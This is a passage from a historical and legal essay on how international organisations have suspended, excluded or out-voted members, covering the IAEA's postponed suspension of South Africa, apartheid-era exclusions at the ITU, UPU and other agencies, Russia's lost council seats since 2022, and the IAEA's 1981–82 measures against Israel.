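South Africa made use of the three months before the Conference met. Its Minister of Economic Affairs and Technology, Danie Steyn, visited Blix in July to discuss the enrichment plant and the NPT. In August South Africa ratified two conventions on nuclear accidents, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1987). Blix had suggested in March that it do so.

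On 21 September, the day the Conference opened, President P. W. Botha announced that South Africa was prepared to begin talks with each of the nuclear-weapon states on the possibility of signing the NPT. He added that the nature of the talks "will depend on the outcome of the thirty-first General Conference". He was clearly warning delegates that they might lose the talks if they suspended South Africa that week.

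Four days later the Conference voted 60 to 28 to postpone the question to 1988. It postponed the question again in 1988 and 1989.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Two-thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| December 1979 | Reject South Africa's credentials | 49 | 24 | 9 | 49 |
| October 1986 | Ask the Board to consider recommending suspension | 66 | 26 | 3 | 62 |
| September 1987 | Postpone the decision to 1988 | 60 | 28 | 4 | 59 |
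| September 1988 | Postpone the decision to 1989 | 58 | 27 | 4 | 57 |
| September 1989 | Postpone the decision to 1990 | 59 | 26 | 4 | 57 |

Although every one of these majorities reached two-thirds, the African group did not call the vote on suspension, because a vote to postpone could attract governments that would not have voted to suspend. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twelfth Plenary Meeting* (1988), India's delegate, Srinivasan, told the Conference that the African states had given up their original draft, which "more than one third of those voting would probably have opposed".

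The vote counts support him. In both 1987 and 1988, suspension would have failed if two of the states that voted to postpone had voted no, or if five of them had abstained. Peru voted to postpone in 1987 but said that suspension would not solve the problem. Uruguay voted to postpone in 1988, having abstained the year before because it objected to suspension in principle. Mexico's delegate voted the same way and hoped that a vote on suspension would never be necessary. The African group might also have gained a few votes. The Philippines abstained in 1989 because of the paragraph deferring action, apparently wanting something firmer. Still, the African group had good reason to fear defeat, which would have given South Africa a victory and ended the threat of suspension for that year.

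Botha's offer made the problem worse by giving governments that had doubts a respectable reason to wait. The Netherlands' delegate said in 1987 that South Africa seemed to be changing its nuclear policy and deserved the chance to do so. Syria's delegate called the offer an "enticement for certain delegations", according to the IAEA, and did not believe it was serious.

Very little came of it in the first year. Blix wrote to South Africa in October 1987 to offer informal talks on a standard NPT safeguards agreement. He reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1988) that none had taken place by September 1988 and that talks on the enrichment plant had made no progress either. South Africa did ask to meet the three NPT depositary governments, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. They met on 12 August 1988, six weeks before delegates would again consider suspension.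 Iraq's delegate called the timing an obvious attempt to influence the Conference. That year's resolution, also titled *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1988), was harsher in tone. In it, the Conference "vehemently condemns" South Africa but postpones the decision for another year.

In 1989 the African group resubmitted the 1988 text unchanged. Nigeria's delegate, Mgbokwere, accused South Africa of using the prospect of its accession to the NPT to weaken the Conference's resolve, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1989). Cuba's delegate complained of the "same charade" before every session and said any state could join the treaty by signing and ratifying it, without such a fuss. Kennedy replied that the depositaries would meet South Africa again in December and that the resolution might make South Africa less likely to join.

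### Had South Africa violated the Statute?

Even with the votes, the African group would have had a difficult legal case. Article XIX.B applies to a member that persistently violates the Statute or an agreement made under it. As far as the IAEA could tell, South Africa was keeping its agreements, and Blix reported no particular problems with inspections at the plants open to them. Supporters of suspension therefore had to find a breach of the Statute itself.

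They relied first on Article III.B.1, under which the IAEA conducts its activities in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations. They argued that apartheid and the occupation of Namibia violated those purposes and principles. South Africa had continued both for years despite repeated resolutions, so the violation was persistent.

Kennedy answered in 1986 that Article III.B.1 "clearly placed an obligation on the Agency, not on any individual Member State". He was right on the text, because a member's own conduct does not breach an obligation that binds only the Agency. The UN Charter's expulsion clause also counts against the African reading. It refers to violations of the Charter's "Principles", but the drafters of the IAEA Statute, who used almost the same formula a decade later, wrote "provisions of this Statute". They could have copied the Charter's wording if they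 had wanted members to answer to the IAEA for breaches of UN principles.

From 1987 the supporters also cited Article IV.B, perhaps because Kennedy's objection had shown that Article III alone was a weak basis for their case. Article IV.B was a better choice because it does concern the conduct of states. It requires the Board and the Conference to consider whether a prospective member is able and willing to act in accordance with the UN Charter. Algeria's delegate argued in 1988 that membership depended on meeting this standard, as well as on fulfilling the Statute's obligations in good faith.

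Article IV.B sets conditions for admission and contains no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them. South Africa was never assessed against those conditions because, as a founder, it joined under a separate clause by signing and ratifying the Statute. The Algerian argument still has some force, since it would be strange to require new members to respect the Charter while letting founders ignore it. But that is a reason to amend the Statute, and only a generous reading of the existing text would support finding that South Africa had already violated it.

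Supporters also cited South Africa's refusal to meet the Conference's repeated demands that it put all its nuclear plants under safeguards. Egypt's delegate used this refusal in 1986 to answer the charge of politicisation. He said that Africans feared South African nuclear weapons, and that wanting inspections to prevent them "was surely not 'politicization'". This is a persuasive defence of keeping the subject on the agenda, but it does not show that South Africa had broken a rule. Under the Statute, the Conference can make recommendations to members, and a state that ignores one has not violated a provision.

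Many of South Africa's critics would also have been uncomfortable with a duty to open every plant to inspection. Brazil, Cuba, India and Pakistan, which had all stayed out of the NPT, voted for the 1986 resolution. Brazil's delegate explained in 1989 that his vote did not imply that the IAEA could impose safeguards on any member, and Argentina's said much the same. Australia's delegate concluded that suspending South Africa alone on this ground would apply the principle selectively.

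As late as 1989, American delegates insisted that nobody had proved South Africa could make nuclear weapons, but van Wyk notes in *From the Nuclear Laager to the Non-Proliferation Club* that it produced six nuclear devices. Even proof might not have satisfied Article XIX.B, because the Statute does not forbid a member to build weapons from its own uranium in its own plants, and five members openly had nuclear arsenals. Supporters of suspension would have had to show that South Africa had misused IAEA assistance or material under safeguards.

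The opponents of suspension had the better legal case on every ground, but it gave South Africa less protection than this suggests. No judge reviews IAEA resolutions before the Conference votes on them, and two-thirds of those voting could have adopted the African interpretation of the Statute and acted on it. Britain's delegate, speaking for the European Community, complained that the Conference had declared South Africa guilty in paragraph 11 before the Board was asked to consider the matter. Kennedy said in 1987 that the United States would not consider itself bound by the African interpretation. South Africa's protection came instead from the number of governments that agreed with the opponents or preferred not to find out what suspension would do.

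### Did the threat bring South Africa into the NPT?

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Supporters of suspension could credit four years of pressure, while opponents could reply that South Africa had joined without being suspended.

The best evidence that the pressure had an effect is the timing of the first offer. South Africa had said before 1987 that it would consider joining if certain conditions were met, and it repeated this to Blix in February 1987. According to van Wyk, however, it first indicated an intention to join in 1987. Botha made his statement three months after the Board's recommendation, on the first day of the Conference, and tied the talks to what the Conference would do. His statement is very hard to explain without the threat of suspension. The meeting with the depositaries in August 1988 fits this pattern.

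South Africa's ratification of the accident conventions after the Board's vote is weaker evidence, because the country had its own reasons to want early warning and help after a nuclear accident. By early April 1987, two months before the Board voted, negotiators had also settled the terms of new inspections at a laboratory for handling radioactive material. The threat therefore does not explain those inspections, which began on 1 September.

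None of this committed South Africa to giving up its weapons. An assessment from before the September 1988 Conference, available as *South Africa* (2023), predicted that Botha would open negotiations, seek concessions from nuclear suppliers and the IAEA, and delay as long as he could. He saw political, technical and economic advantages in joining but feared a backlash in municipal elections. The assessment also judged South Africa unlikely to sacrifice its weapons capability even if it joined. The forecast of delay proved accurate over the next year.

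The changes that followed were mostly outside Vienna. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed agreements that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of some 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola, where South African forces had been fighting. South Africa had built its weapons partly out of fear of a Soviet-backed attack, and that fear now had much less basis. F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha in 1989, soon ordered the weapons dismantled, and began the negotiations that ended apartheid. His government had another reason to act quickly, because any weapons it kept would pass to whoever won a free election.

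De Klerk gave his own account of the decision to parliament in March 1993, when he revealed that the weapons had existed. He pointed to the settlement in Angola and Namibia and the end of the Cold War, and said that a nuclear deterrent had become an obstacle to South Africa's foreign relations. His account may understate the effect of isolation, since a politician would rather describe a strategic choice than a surrender to pressure. But even on a generous estimate, the IAEA's part in that isolation was small. South Africa also faced a UN arms embargo and trade sanctions, which harmed it far more than losing a seat it had not tried to use since 1979.

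The order of events is the strongest reason to doubt that the threat of suspension was decisive. From June 1987 to the end of 1988, when the Board's recommendation was recent and the Angolan war was still going on, South Africa offered little more than talks. It gave up its weapons and joined the treaty after the war ended, although the threat had not grown; Nigeria's resolution in September 1989 repeated the previous year's word for word.

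The opposite claim, that South Africa joined the NPT because it had not been suspended, is no easier to establish. A state can join the NPT without belonging to the IAEA, so suspension would not have legally prevented South Africa from joining. Eklund had feared that South Africa's treatment in 1979 would damage inspections already agreed, but it had not done so. By 1986 the IAEA was inspecting the French-built power station at Koeberg under an agreement that included France, so South Africa could not have ended those inspections without a quarrel with its supplier. The enrichment plants stayed closed to inspectors, but South Africa had also kept the pilot plant closed before New Delhi, when it was still attending every Conference.

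The threat most plausibly deserves modest credit. It probably pushed Botha to make a public offer sooner than he would have liked, and that offer led to talks with the NPT depositaries, which were already under way when de Klerk took office.

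## Demoting a member without a suspension vote

South Africa stayed in the IAEA because its opponents could not count on two-thirds of the votes. In several other agencies, the charter gave them no power to suspend a member for apartheid. Majorities there pressed South Africa to resign, kept its delegates out of meetings and, at the UPU, declared it expelled without any legal basis. Spain's earlier departure from ICAO shows what happens when members try to amend the charter first. Since 2022, governments that want to demote Russia have had more success by voting for another country when Russia's seat comes up for election, which requires no special power.

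### Amending the charter: Spain at ICAO

When an agency has no power to suspend or remove a member, amending its founding treaty is the most respectable solution but also the slowest. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly recommended barring Franco's government in Spain from UN agencies, and made its cooperation agreement with ICAO, then a new body, conditional on ICAO's compliance. ICAO's founding treaty had no clause for removing a member on such grounds, so in May 1947 its Assembly approved Article 93 bis, the rule on automatic departure.

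Spain dropped out of ICAO that year, although the amendment did not take legal effect until 1961, when enough governments had ratified it. By then it no longer served its original purpose, because the General Assembly had withdrawn its recommendation in 1950 and Spain had returned to ICAO and, in 1955, joined the UN.

In 1947 Spain was still a full member of ICAO with every right to attend, and it could have objected on that basis. Its absence left ICAO without a country that lies under the air routes from Europe to West Africa and South America. ICAO did gain a permanent rule, whereas the WHO's 1965 amendment on racial discrimination has not become one.

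### Pressure to leave: the FAO, the WHO and the ILO

By the early 1960s the newly independent African states had enough votes to put pressure on South Africa across the UN's agencies. South Africa gave notice that it would withdraw from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 1963 and from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, in 1964. It also stopped taking part in the WHO, whose Assembly suspended South Africa's vote in March 1964. Of the three agencies, only the WHO already had a power it could use, under the clause on "exceptional circumstances".

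At a meeting in Geneva on 28–30 June 1963, the ILO's governing body resolved to exclude South Africa from ILO meetings, according to South African History Online's *30 June 1963*. A government excluded in this way has little reason to stay, since it pays dues to an organisation whose meetings it can't attend.

Pressing a state to resign is legally convenient for the majority. A state that resigns cannot claim that it was expelled unlawfully, and the other members never have to prove a violation or even agree on one. The pressure itself is still open to objection, because a body with no power to suspend a member should not be able to get the same result by making membership worthless.

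The ILO probably lost the most. Apartheid reserved skilled jobs for white workers and denied black workers ordinary trade union rights, so the ILO, unlike the IAEA and the UPU, could condemn it without leaving its own field. South Africa's resignation took effect in 1966, after the two years' notice that the ILO's constitution requires. The ILO kept publishing reports about apartheid, but it could no longer question South Africa as a member. Pushing a state out makes much less sense for a body that supervises how the state treats its workers than for members who want nothing more to do with it.

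Some of the harm from South Africa's absence from FAO and WHO meetings fell on people who had no say in apartheid. Epidemics and animal diseases cross borders, so South Africa's neighbours had an interest in its health and veterinary officials attending.

### Barring delegates from meetings: the ITU and WIPO

At the ITU, which coordinates radio frequencies and telephone standards, the majority let South Africa remain a member but shut it out of meetings. The exclusion began in 1965, after a plenipotentiary conference (the ITU's highest meeting) in Montreux, according to *International Telecommunication*, a summary by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO).

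The exclusion did little to change South Africa's legal position. Two years later, the country could not attend ITU meetings but was a party to the organisation's current treaty, the 1965 convention, and bound by it. The ITU's secretariat had told members that South Africa had acceded both for itself and for South West Africa, as Namibia was then called. The United Nations' *Question of South West Africa* (1967) contains a letter of protest from the Byelorussian Soviet republic, which had its own UN seat. The letter called this illegal because the UN had ended South Africa's mandate over the territory.

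South Africa's neighbours, the African states most opposed to apartheid, kept its duties in place but took away its influence, much as FATF does with a suspended member. This was sensible for telecommunications, because a state that no longer follows the common rules on radio frequencies can interfere with ships' radios and its neighbours' broadcasts. The ITU lost whatever South African engineers might have contributed to its standards, but that loss was probably small compared with the damage an unregulated transmitter can do.

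In 1973, 1982 and 1989, ITU plenipotentiary conferences adopted resolutions excluding South Africa, according to the ITU's *South Africa to resume its full rights in the International Telecommunication Union* (1994). The 1989 resolution was to apply until South Africa eliminated apartheid. The ITU's Council repealed it in May 1994, days after the country's first free election.

Finland objected that rejecting South Africa's credentials at the IAEA amounted to suspension by another route. That objection is stronger against the ITU, which excluded South Africa from every conference and meeting for decades, whereas the IAEA's decision covered one session. The ITU's constitution also had no suspension clause that the majority could claim to be imitating. The best defence of the exclusion is that South Africa remained in the treaty and, at least from 1989, the exclusion had a clear end point.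 Those features make it a well-designed suspension, but they do not show that the ITU had the power to impose one.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers treaties on patents and trademarks. In 1977 its Coordination Committee, a smaller governing body, decided to keep South Africa out of meetings. A 1979 proposal to exclude South Africa formally failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the full Conference, but the country remained barred because the committee's decision still stood.

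A two-thirds rule lets a large minority protect a member from exclusion. At WIPO, that minority won the vote and preserved South Africa's formal membership, but it could not get the country's delegates admitted to meetings. This is hard to defend, because the rule protects members very little if a committee can do in practice what the full membership has just refused to do.

### Expulsion without a power: the UPU

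The UPU sets the rules by which countries deliver each other's mail. Its Congress, which normally meets every five years, took action against South Africa at five meetings in a row, although the UPU's constitution had no provision for expelling a member.

| Congress | Action against South Africa |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1964 | Expulsion, by 58 votes to 30 with 26 abstentions |
| Tokyo, 1969 | A second resolution on expulsion |
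| Lausanne, 1974 | Exclusion from that Congress and all other meetings |
| Rio de Janeiro, 1979 | Expulsion, by a simple majority |
| Hamburg, 1984 | Expulsion confirmed, with a bar on readmission while apartheid lasts |

*Universal Postal Union* (1966), a summary of the organisation's activities, describes the Vienna vote. The majority was one vote short of two-thirds of the votes cast. Several delegates argued that the resolution was illegal because the UPU could expel a country only for violating its own regulations. The South African delegate stayed in his seat after the vote until African delegates demanded that he leave and the presiding officer asked him to go.

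The Universal Postal Union's Congress expelled South Africa more than once, which suggests that the early resolutions did not settle much, since a valid expulsion should not need repeating. The Union's *Compendium of Congress decisions* (1985) reprints two of the later resolutions. In the 1974 resolution, the Congress cited the ITU's exclusion of South Africa the year before as a precedent, and argued that South Africa "has of its own accord excluded itself in law from the international community". This was an ingenious way around the Congress's lack of a power to expel members, because if South Africa had excluded itself, the Congress was only recording the fact. The same reasoning would let a majority remove any member it disapproved of strongly enough.

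The 1979 resolution contains hardly any argument. It recalls the 1974 decision, observes that South Africa persists in apartheid, and expels the country. It cites no article of the UPU's constitution, presumably because none provided for expulsion.

Western governments recorded their objections when they signed that year's postal treaties, in declarations published in the United Nations' *Constitution de l'Union postale universelle* (1981). The nine members of the European Community said the decision had no legal basis and that they still considered South Africa a member. Japan added that a simple majority was not enough for such an important question. The United States said it would keep treating any country expelled in this way as a member in its postal relations. Canada said it would have to review its relations, including its financial commitments, with any organisation whose members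 insisted on breaking its constitution.

Most of these governments condemned apartheid in the same statements, so they were not simply protecting South Africa. They could also make the expulsion largely ineffective by themselves, because mail passes between national post offices. If the American, European and Japanese post offices kept exchanging mail with South Africa, the Rio resolution would stop few letters. Continuing the exchange spared the public disruption, but it also showed the UPU's members that some of them would ignore a decision of its highest body.

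South Africa then acceded to the UPU's constitution, which it could do because it was still a member of the UN. Switzerland, which handled the UPU's treaty paperwork and had itself rejected the expulsion as legally invalid, notified the other members of the accession on 19 June 1981. The accession fitted awkwardly with the Western position, since a country that has never left an organisation has no need to join it again, but it gave South Africa a claim to membership whether or not the 1979 expulsion was valid.

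In February 1982, the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the Expulsion of South Africa from the Universal Postal Union* accused the European Community of manoeuvring to reverse the expulsion and asked African delegates to have the expulsion repeated in every revision of the UPU's treaties. It also described the 1979 decision as unanimous, but declarations by a dozen governments contradict this.

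The Universal Postal Union's 1984 Congress in Hamburg confirmed South Africa's expulsion by secret ballot. It also decided that South Africa could not use its UN membership to gain readmission while it practised apartheid, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant les Actes signés au XIXe Congrès postal universel d'Hambourg* (1985). This made the legal problem worse, because the Congress was using a resolution to take away a right that the Union's constitution gave every UN member. The Swiss government again called the decision illegal, and told its parliament that mail between Switzerland and South Africa should not be affected.

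In 1984 Arab governments tried to use the precedent New Zealand had warned about in 1979, proposing to expel Israel over its occupation of southern Lebanon and its refusal to carry out UN resolutions on the Palestinians. The United States said that if the proposal passed, it would withdraw its delegation at once, suspend its participation and stop paying. West Germany moved to strike the proposal from the agenda, and the Congress agreed by 73 votes to 32 with 15 abstentions, according to JTA's *Postal Union Rejects Arab Move to Expel Israel*.

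The precedent clearly made the attempt easier, since nobody could object that the UPU did not expel members. But most delegates distinguished the two cases, or at least did not want to lose the American contribution. Fears that one expulsion would lead to another were overstated here. The real harm was that the Congress spent its time on these fights, and risked its funding, for a measure that barely affected the mail.

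### Voting for somebody else: Russia since 2022

A state that loses an election to a governing council no longer helps run the organisation between assemblies, but it keeps its membership, its duties and its vote in the full assembly. Nobody has to find a legal ground or prove a violation, because governments may vote for whom they like without explaining why.

Russia first lost a council seat this way at ICAO in October 2022, when it received 80 votes and needed 86. In December 2023 it lost its seat on the council of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping. It failed to win back either seat in 2025.

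Russia has now lost four elections for a seat on the Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation. It had sat on the council since the organisation began. In November 2023, four countries stood for three Eastern European seats and Russia came last, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023).

Lithuania's entry as a fourth candidate forced a contest for the three seats, which Russia, Ukraine and Poland could otherwise have taken unopposed. The Ukrainian and Lithuanian foreign ministers agreed on the late candidacy together, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine and Lithuania jointly put paid to Russia's election bid* (2023). A Ukrainian diplomat told the paper that many delegations had voted for both Lithuania and Ukraine because they assumed Russia would win a seat anyway. If that is right, some of the governments that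 helped remove Russia thought their votes would be only symbolic.

| Election | Winners | Russia | Ballots naming Russia (estimate) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| November 2023 (3 seats) | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 65 | 50% |
| November 2025 (2 seats) | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107 | 51 | 36% |
| November 2026 (2 seats) | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 | 34% |

The figures for 2025 come from TASS, the Russian state news agency, and those for 2026 from UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026), which counts the 2026 defeat as the fourth in a row. The other defeat was in 2024. The percentages are accurate only if every delegation used all its votes. If some did not, Russia's true share is lower.

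One more vote would not have given Russia a seat, because three other candidates had more than 66 votes. At least six delegations would have had to switch from Lithuania to Russia. TASS reported in 2023 that Russia had needed 66 votes, which wrongly suggests that a single delegation decided the matter.

Russia did worse in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, though nobody could claim to be surprised by then. The comparison is not quite fair, since a delegation with three votes can more easily spare one for Russia than a delegation with two. But it took a clever manoeuvre to defeat Russia in 2023, and in 2026 it finished more than 60 votes behind the next candidate. One defeat seems to make later ones easier, perhaps because governments saw that nothing terrible followed the 2023 vote.

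#### Russia's objections

Russia has a stronger legal argument than its rhetoric suggests. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives Eastern Europe five of the Council's 41 seats and provides that one of them should go, "as a rule", to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. *Россия не вошла в исполнительный совет ОЗХО на 2026 год* (Герцен, 2025) reports that the Russian foreign ministry called that year's result political and said Russia met all the criteria for membership. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, so the vote was lawful. Still, four defeats in a row begin to suggest that members are no longer treating Russia's exclusion as an exception, and other states with large chemical industries may notice that the provision did not protect Russia.

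After the 2026 vote, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained more broadly that countries with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council, which would let them change the Convention's provisions (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*).

A decision of substance needs 28 of the 41 votes, so any 14 members can block one. If the Western bloc has exactly 14 seats and one of them goes to Russia, the bloc could no longer block decisions alone. Tarabrin described this possible veto as a takeover, but 14 members cannot pass anything by themselves, and even a unanimous Council cannot rewrite the Convention, which has a separate amendment procedure.

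#### What the defeats achieved

During its two years on the Council, Lithuania stepped up efforts to hold Russia accountable for using chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Lithuania's OPCW Executive Council membership*. Replacing Russia with Lithuania added one vote towards the 28 needed on any proposal that Russia would have opposed. That could decide a close vote but is otherwise a modest gain.

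Russia stayed in the OPCW and kept dealing with it. By November 2026 it had sent the organisation about 40 notes in three years alleging that Ukraine had used chemical agents, and Tarabrin, its permanent representative, was negotiating with the secretariat over a visit by experts in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). He complained that some in the organisation did not want the visit to happen. Russia's motives are obviously partisan, but a government that wanted to wreck the OPCW would be unlikely to ask for a visit from its experts.

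So far the harm to the body's work looks small, though Russian officials dispute this. Konstantin Kosachev, a senior Russian senator, told TASS in 2023 that the result significantly weakened the Convention. The result could still do so if Russia decided that an organisation it has no part in running is not worth obeying. But Russia has a reason to be patient, because it can stand for election again and faces no formal penalty that would need a vote to lift.

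### Why the IAEA's Board is different

This method has not removed Russia from its most valuable seat, on the IAEA's Board of Governors. In March 2022 Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, and Russia still occupies it. That month the Board voted 26 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to deplore the invasion. Ukraine has since asked IAEA members to take away Russia's rights in the agency, but they have never voted on suspending Russia.

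Russia can sit on the Board without being elected. Under the Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and then the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. Russia builds and fuels reactors in many countries, so the Board could not credibly leave it out of the ten.

The founders meant these seats to be secure. According to Mayhew, some of the twelve governments that negotiated the Statute in 1956 openly called the designated places "permanent seats". Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. India feared a nuclear version of colonial rule. Egypt said that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. In 1977, the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt as the most advanced country in Africa.

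That episode shows that designation can fail to protect a state, but also why Russia is safer than South Africa was. South Africa held a regional place, so the Board only had to choose one other African country over it, and could pretend that the choice was technical. To remove Russia, a majority of governors would have to find that at least ten countries were more advanced. They could vote that way, but the United States, France, China and the other designated members hold their seats under the same wording. If the Board ignores that wording in Russia's case, every designated seat becomes political, and few of the holders would want that.

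Formal suspension would be no easier, because an invasion does not obviously count as a persistent violation of the Statute. Ukraine has a stronger case than the African group had in 1987, because Russia's conduct directly affects nuclear safety and the IAEA's access to a plant under safeguards. But the Statute does not expressly forbid a member from occupying another member's reactor, presumably because its drafters did not foresee this in 1956.

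Another reason for caution is that Russia could expel the IAEA experts stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, who depend on Russian forces to let them in and out. This risk is immediate, whereas Eklund's warning about inspections in South Africa was partly a guess about how a government might react. Ukraine would suffer most from a nuclear accident that the experts might have helped to prevent.

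Keeping Russia in the IAEA has not prevented conflict there. Russia's mission in Vienna said that the General Conference of September 2026 had failed to adopt any of its five traditional resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). On the same day, Russia's foreign ministry dismissed a resolution on Ukraine, drafted by Canada and Ukraine, as legally void, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026). It is hard to know how much of the deadlock came from the war. But anyone who argues that demoting Russia would politicise the IAEA has to compare that outcome with the current agency, which is already badly divided.

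Some of the dispute has moved to the IAEA's staff. By October 2026 the agency had suspended Mikhail Chudakov, a Russian deputy director general whose links to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, had drawn criticism since the seizure of the plant. *IAEA suspends senior Russian official* (Digges, 2026) reported that the reasons were largely unrelated to those links. In November Ukraine demanded that the IAEA cancel the appointment of a sanctioned Russian official, according to UNN. International civil servants are supposed to work for the agency, not their governments, so removing one does not reduce Russia's rights as a member. Staff appointments may still be Ukraine's most realistic target, because the Director General can change them without a vote of the members.

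## Withholding assistance and foreseeing the reaction

IAEA members can also stop the agency's practical help to a state while letting it keep its seat and vote. A state requests projects, the Board approves them and the secretariat carries them out, so ending one takes little more than an instruction to the staff. The IAEA has cut off help in this way to Israel, North Korea and Iran. None of the three relied on this help for its main nuclear plants, and the reactions of these states and their allies mattered much more than the help did.

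### The 1981 cut in assistance to Israel

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq was a party to the NPT, while Israel had stayed out of the treaty and kept some of its own plants closed to inspectors. Israel's delegate, Eilam, later said his government had acted only when it was certain that Iraq was on the verge of producing nuclear bombs.

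Five days after the raid, the Board condemned it, recommended ending technical assistance to Israel, and asked the General Conference to consider suspending Israel's rights of membership. On 26 September the Conference adopted the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre and Its Implications* (1981), which stopped assistance immediately. The Conference also agreed to consider suspension a year later if Israel had not complied with Security Council resolution 487, which condemned the raid and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

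A confidential U.S. State Department analysis, *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), put the 1980 assistance at about 145,000 dollars. A country with its own nuclear industry could easily replace that. Eilam told the Conference that Israel was itself helping other developing countries with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The analysis also explains why the Conference did not go further. Iraq first demanded expulsion, which the Statute does not provide for. Many developing countries thought that expelling Israel would conflict with the effort to get inspectors into its plants, so they changed the demand to suspension. The United States was meanwhile trying to assemble a "blocking third" of the votes, and needed Latin American governments that Iraq was also lobbying. It warned that if members suspended Israel, it would leave the Conference and reassess its part in the IAEA.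 Enough undecided members sided with the United States, and Iraq accepted the cut in assistance and a second debate in 1982. The resolution passed by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions.

Few governments objected to withholding assistance from Israel. The European Community's rival draft asked the Board not to consider further assistance to Israel "for the time being". According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982), when the Community's members abstained on the final text, their British spokesman, Kelly, criticised only the threat of suspension. He said it was not the IAEA's job to enforce Security Council resolutions.

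The American delegate, Davis, objected to the cut. He said that every member was entitled to take part in the assistance programme, and that the IAEA should judge projects only on their technical merit and the money available. His objection has some basis in the Statute. Nobody had made the finding of a safeguards breach that Article XII.C requires. The Conference cited only Article XIX.B, on suspension, and had not met its conditions either. The European draft was easier to defend, because the Board chooses which projects to approve in any case and could have approved no new ones for Israel.

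### The credentials vote and the American walkout

State Department analysts expected a calmer Conference in 1982, provided that Israel was not involved in new violence. Israel invaded Lebanon in June. Days before the Conference voted in September, militiamen massacred Palestinians in refugee camps in Beirut, where Israeli forces had taken control.

The vote on suspension came on the morning of Friday 24 September, the last day. Forty-three states voted in favour and 27 against, with 16 abstentions, which left the motion four votes short of the 47 required, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983). Supporters would have had to win over four opponents or 11 abstainers.

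Davis had argued that the raid violated no specific article, that a single action could not be "persistent", and that the Board had never recommended suspension. He was right about the Board, which had only asked the Conference to consider it. Al-Zahawi, for Iraq, replied that the Statute nowhere mentioned universality, and that a principle against ever suspending a member would make Article XIX.B inoperative. This answered the governments that relied on universality alone well, but it did not show that the raid met the wording of the article.

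That afternoon Iraq proposed rejecting Israel's credentials instead, a step that needed only a simple majority. Its delegate said Israel could not represent the people of territories it had annexed and cited the rejection of South Africa's credentials as a precedent. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) describes what happened next.

1. The roll call produced a tie, 40 to 40 with 6 abstentions, and the President, Siazon of the Philippines, announced that the proposal had failed.
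2. Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present during the vote and wished to vote yes.
3. The IAEA's legal director, Herron, advised counting the vote, because a defect of form should not cost a delegation its sovereign right to vote.
4. Siazon accepted the advice. The United States appealed against his ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37.
5. The proposal therefore passed by 41 to 40, and the Conference adopted the credentials report, without Israel, by 41 to 39.

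The ruling is hard to defend. Siazon himself pointed out that in the UN General Assembly a delegation could still vote until the President announced the result. Madagascar's delegate spoke after the announcement, when everyone knew that one vote would decide the outcome. The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. Canada's delegate complained of "devious means" to reach a result that the majority could not achieve directly. Finland had made much the same objection over South Africa in 1979, but the objection was stronger here because the Conference had voted down Israel's suspension a few hours earlier.

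Israel lost almost nothing. The Conference had only an hour left, and the decision lapsed when it closed, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. The American reaction was much more serious. The United States remained a member, but it withdrew from the IAEA's work and stopped all payments while it reviewed its position. By February 1983 it owed $14.5 million, a hundred times the yearly assistance Israel had lost.

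The boycott threatened inspections as well as the budget. American national laboratories, including Los Alamos, did much of the research the IAEA relied on to improve safeguards. A congressional source told the Monitor that the laboratories would break up their teams if money did not arrive by 1 April, which could set the work back six months or more. The IAEA had enough cash to last until November, but a long delay would have meant cutbacks and slower safeguards work.

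The terms of the American return were modest and did not require the Conference to disown its vote or restore Israel's assistance. Congress had agreed to release 10 million dollars if the Board certified that Israel was allowed to "participate fully as a member nation". Israel had been allowed to do so all along, since the credentials vote never affected its membership. But developing countries held half the seats on the Board, and one ambassador warned that the Board would not support a formal vote in Israel's favour. Officials therefore hoped that a letter from the Director General, Hans Blix, would be enough. They did not know whether it would satisfy Senator Robert Kasten, who had written the condition and refused to speak to the State Department. President Reagan decided to lift the boycott later that month, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983).

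### Avoiding a second walkout, 1983–1985

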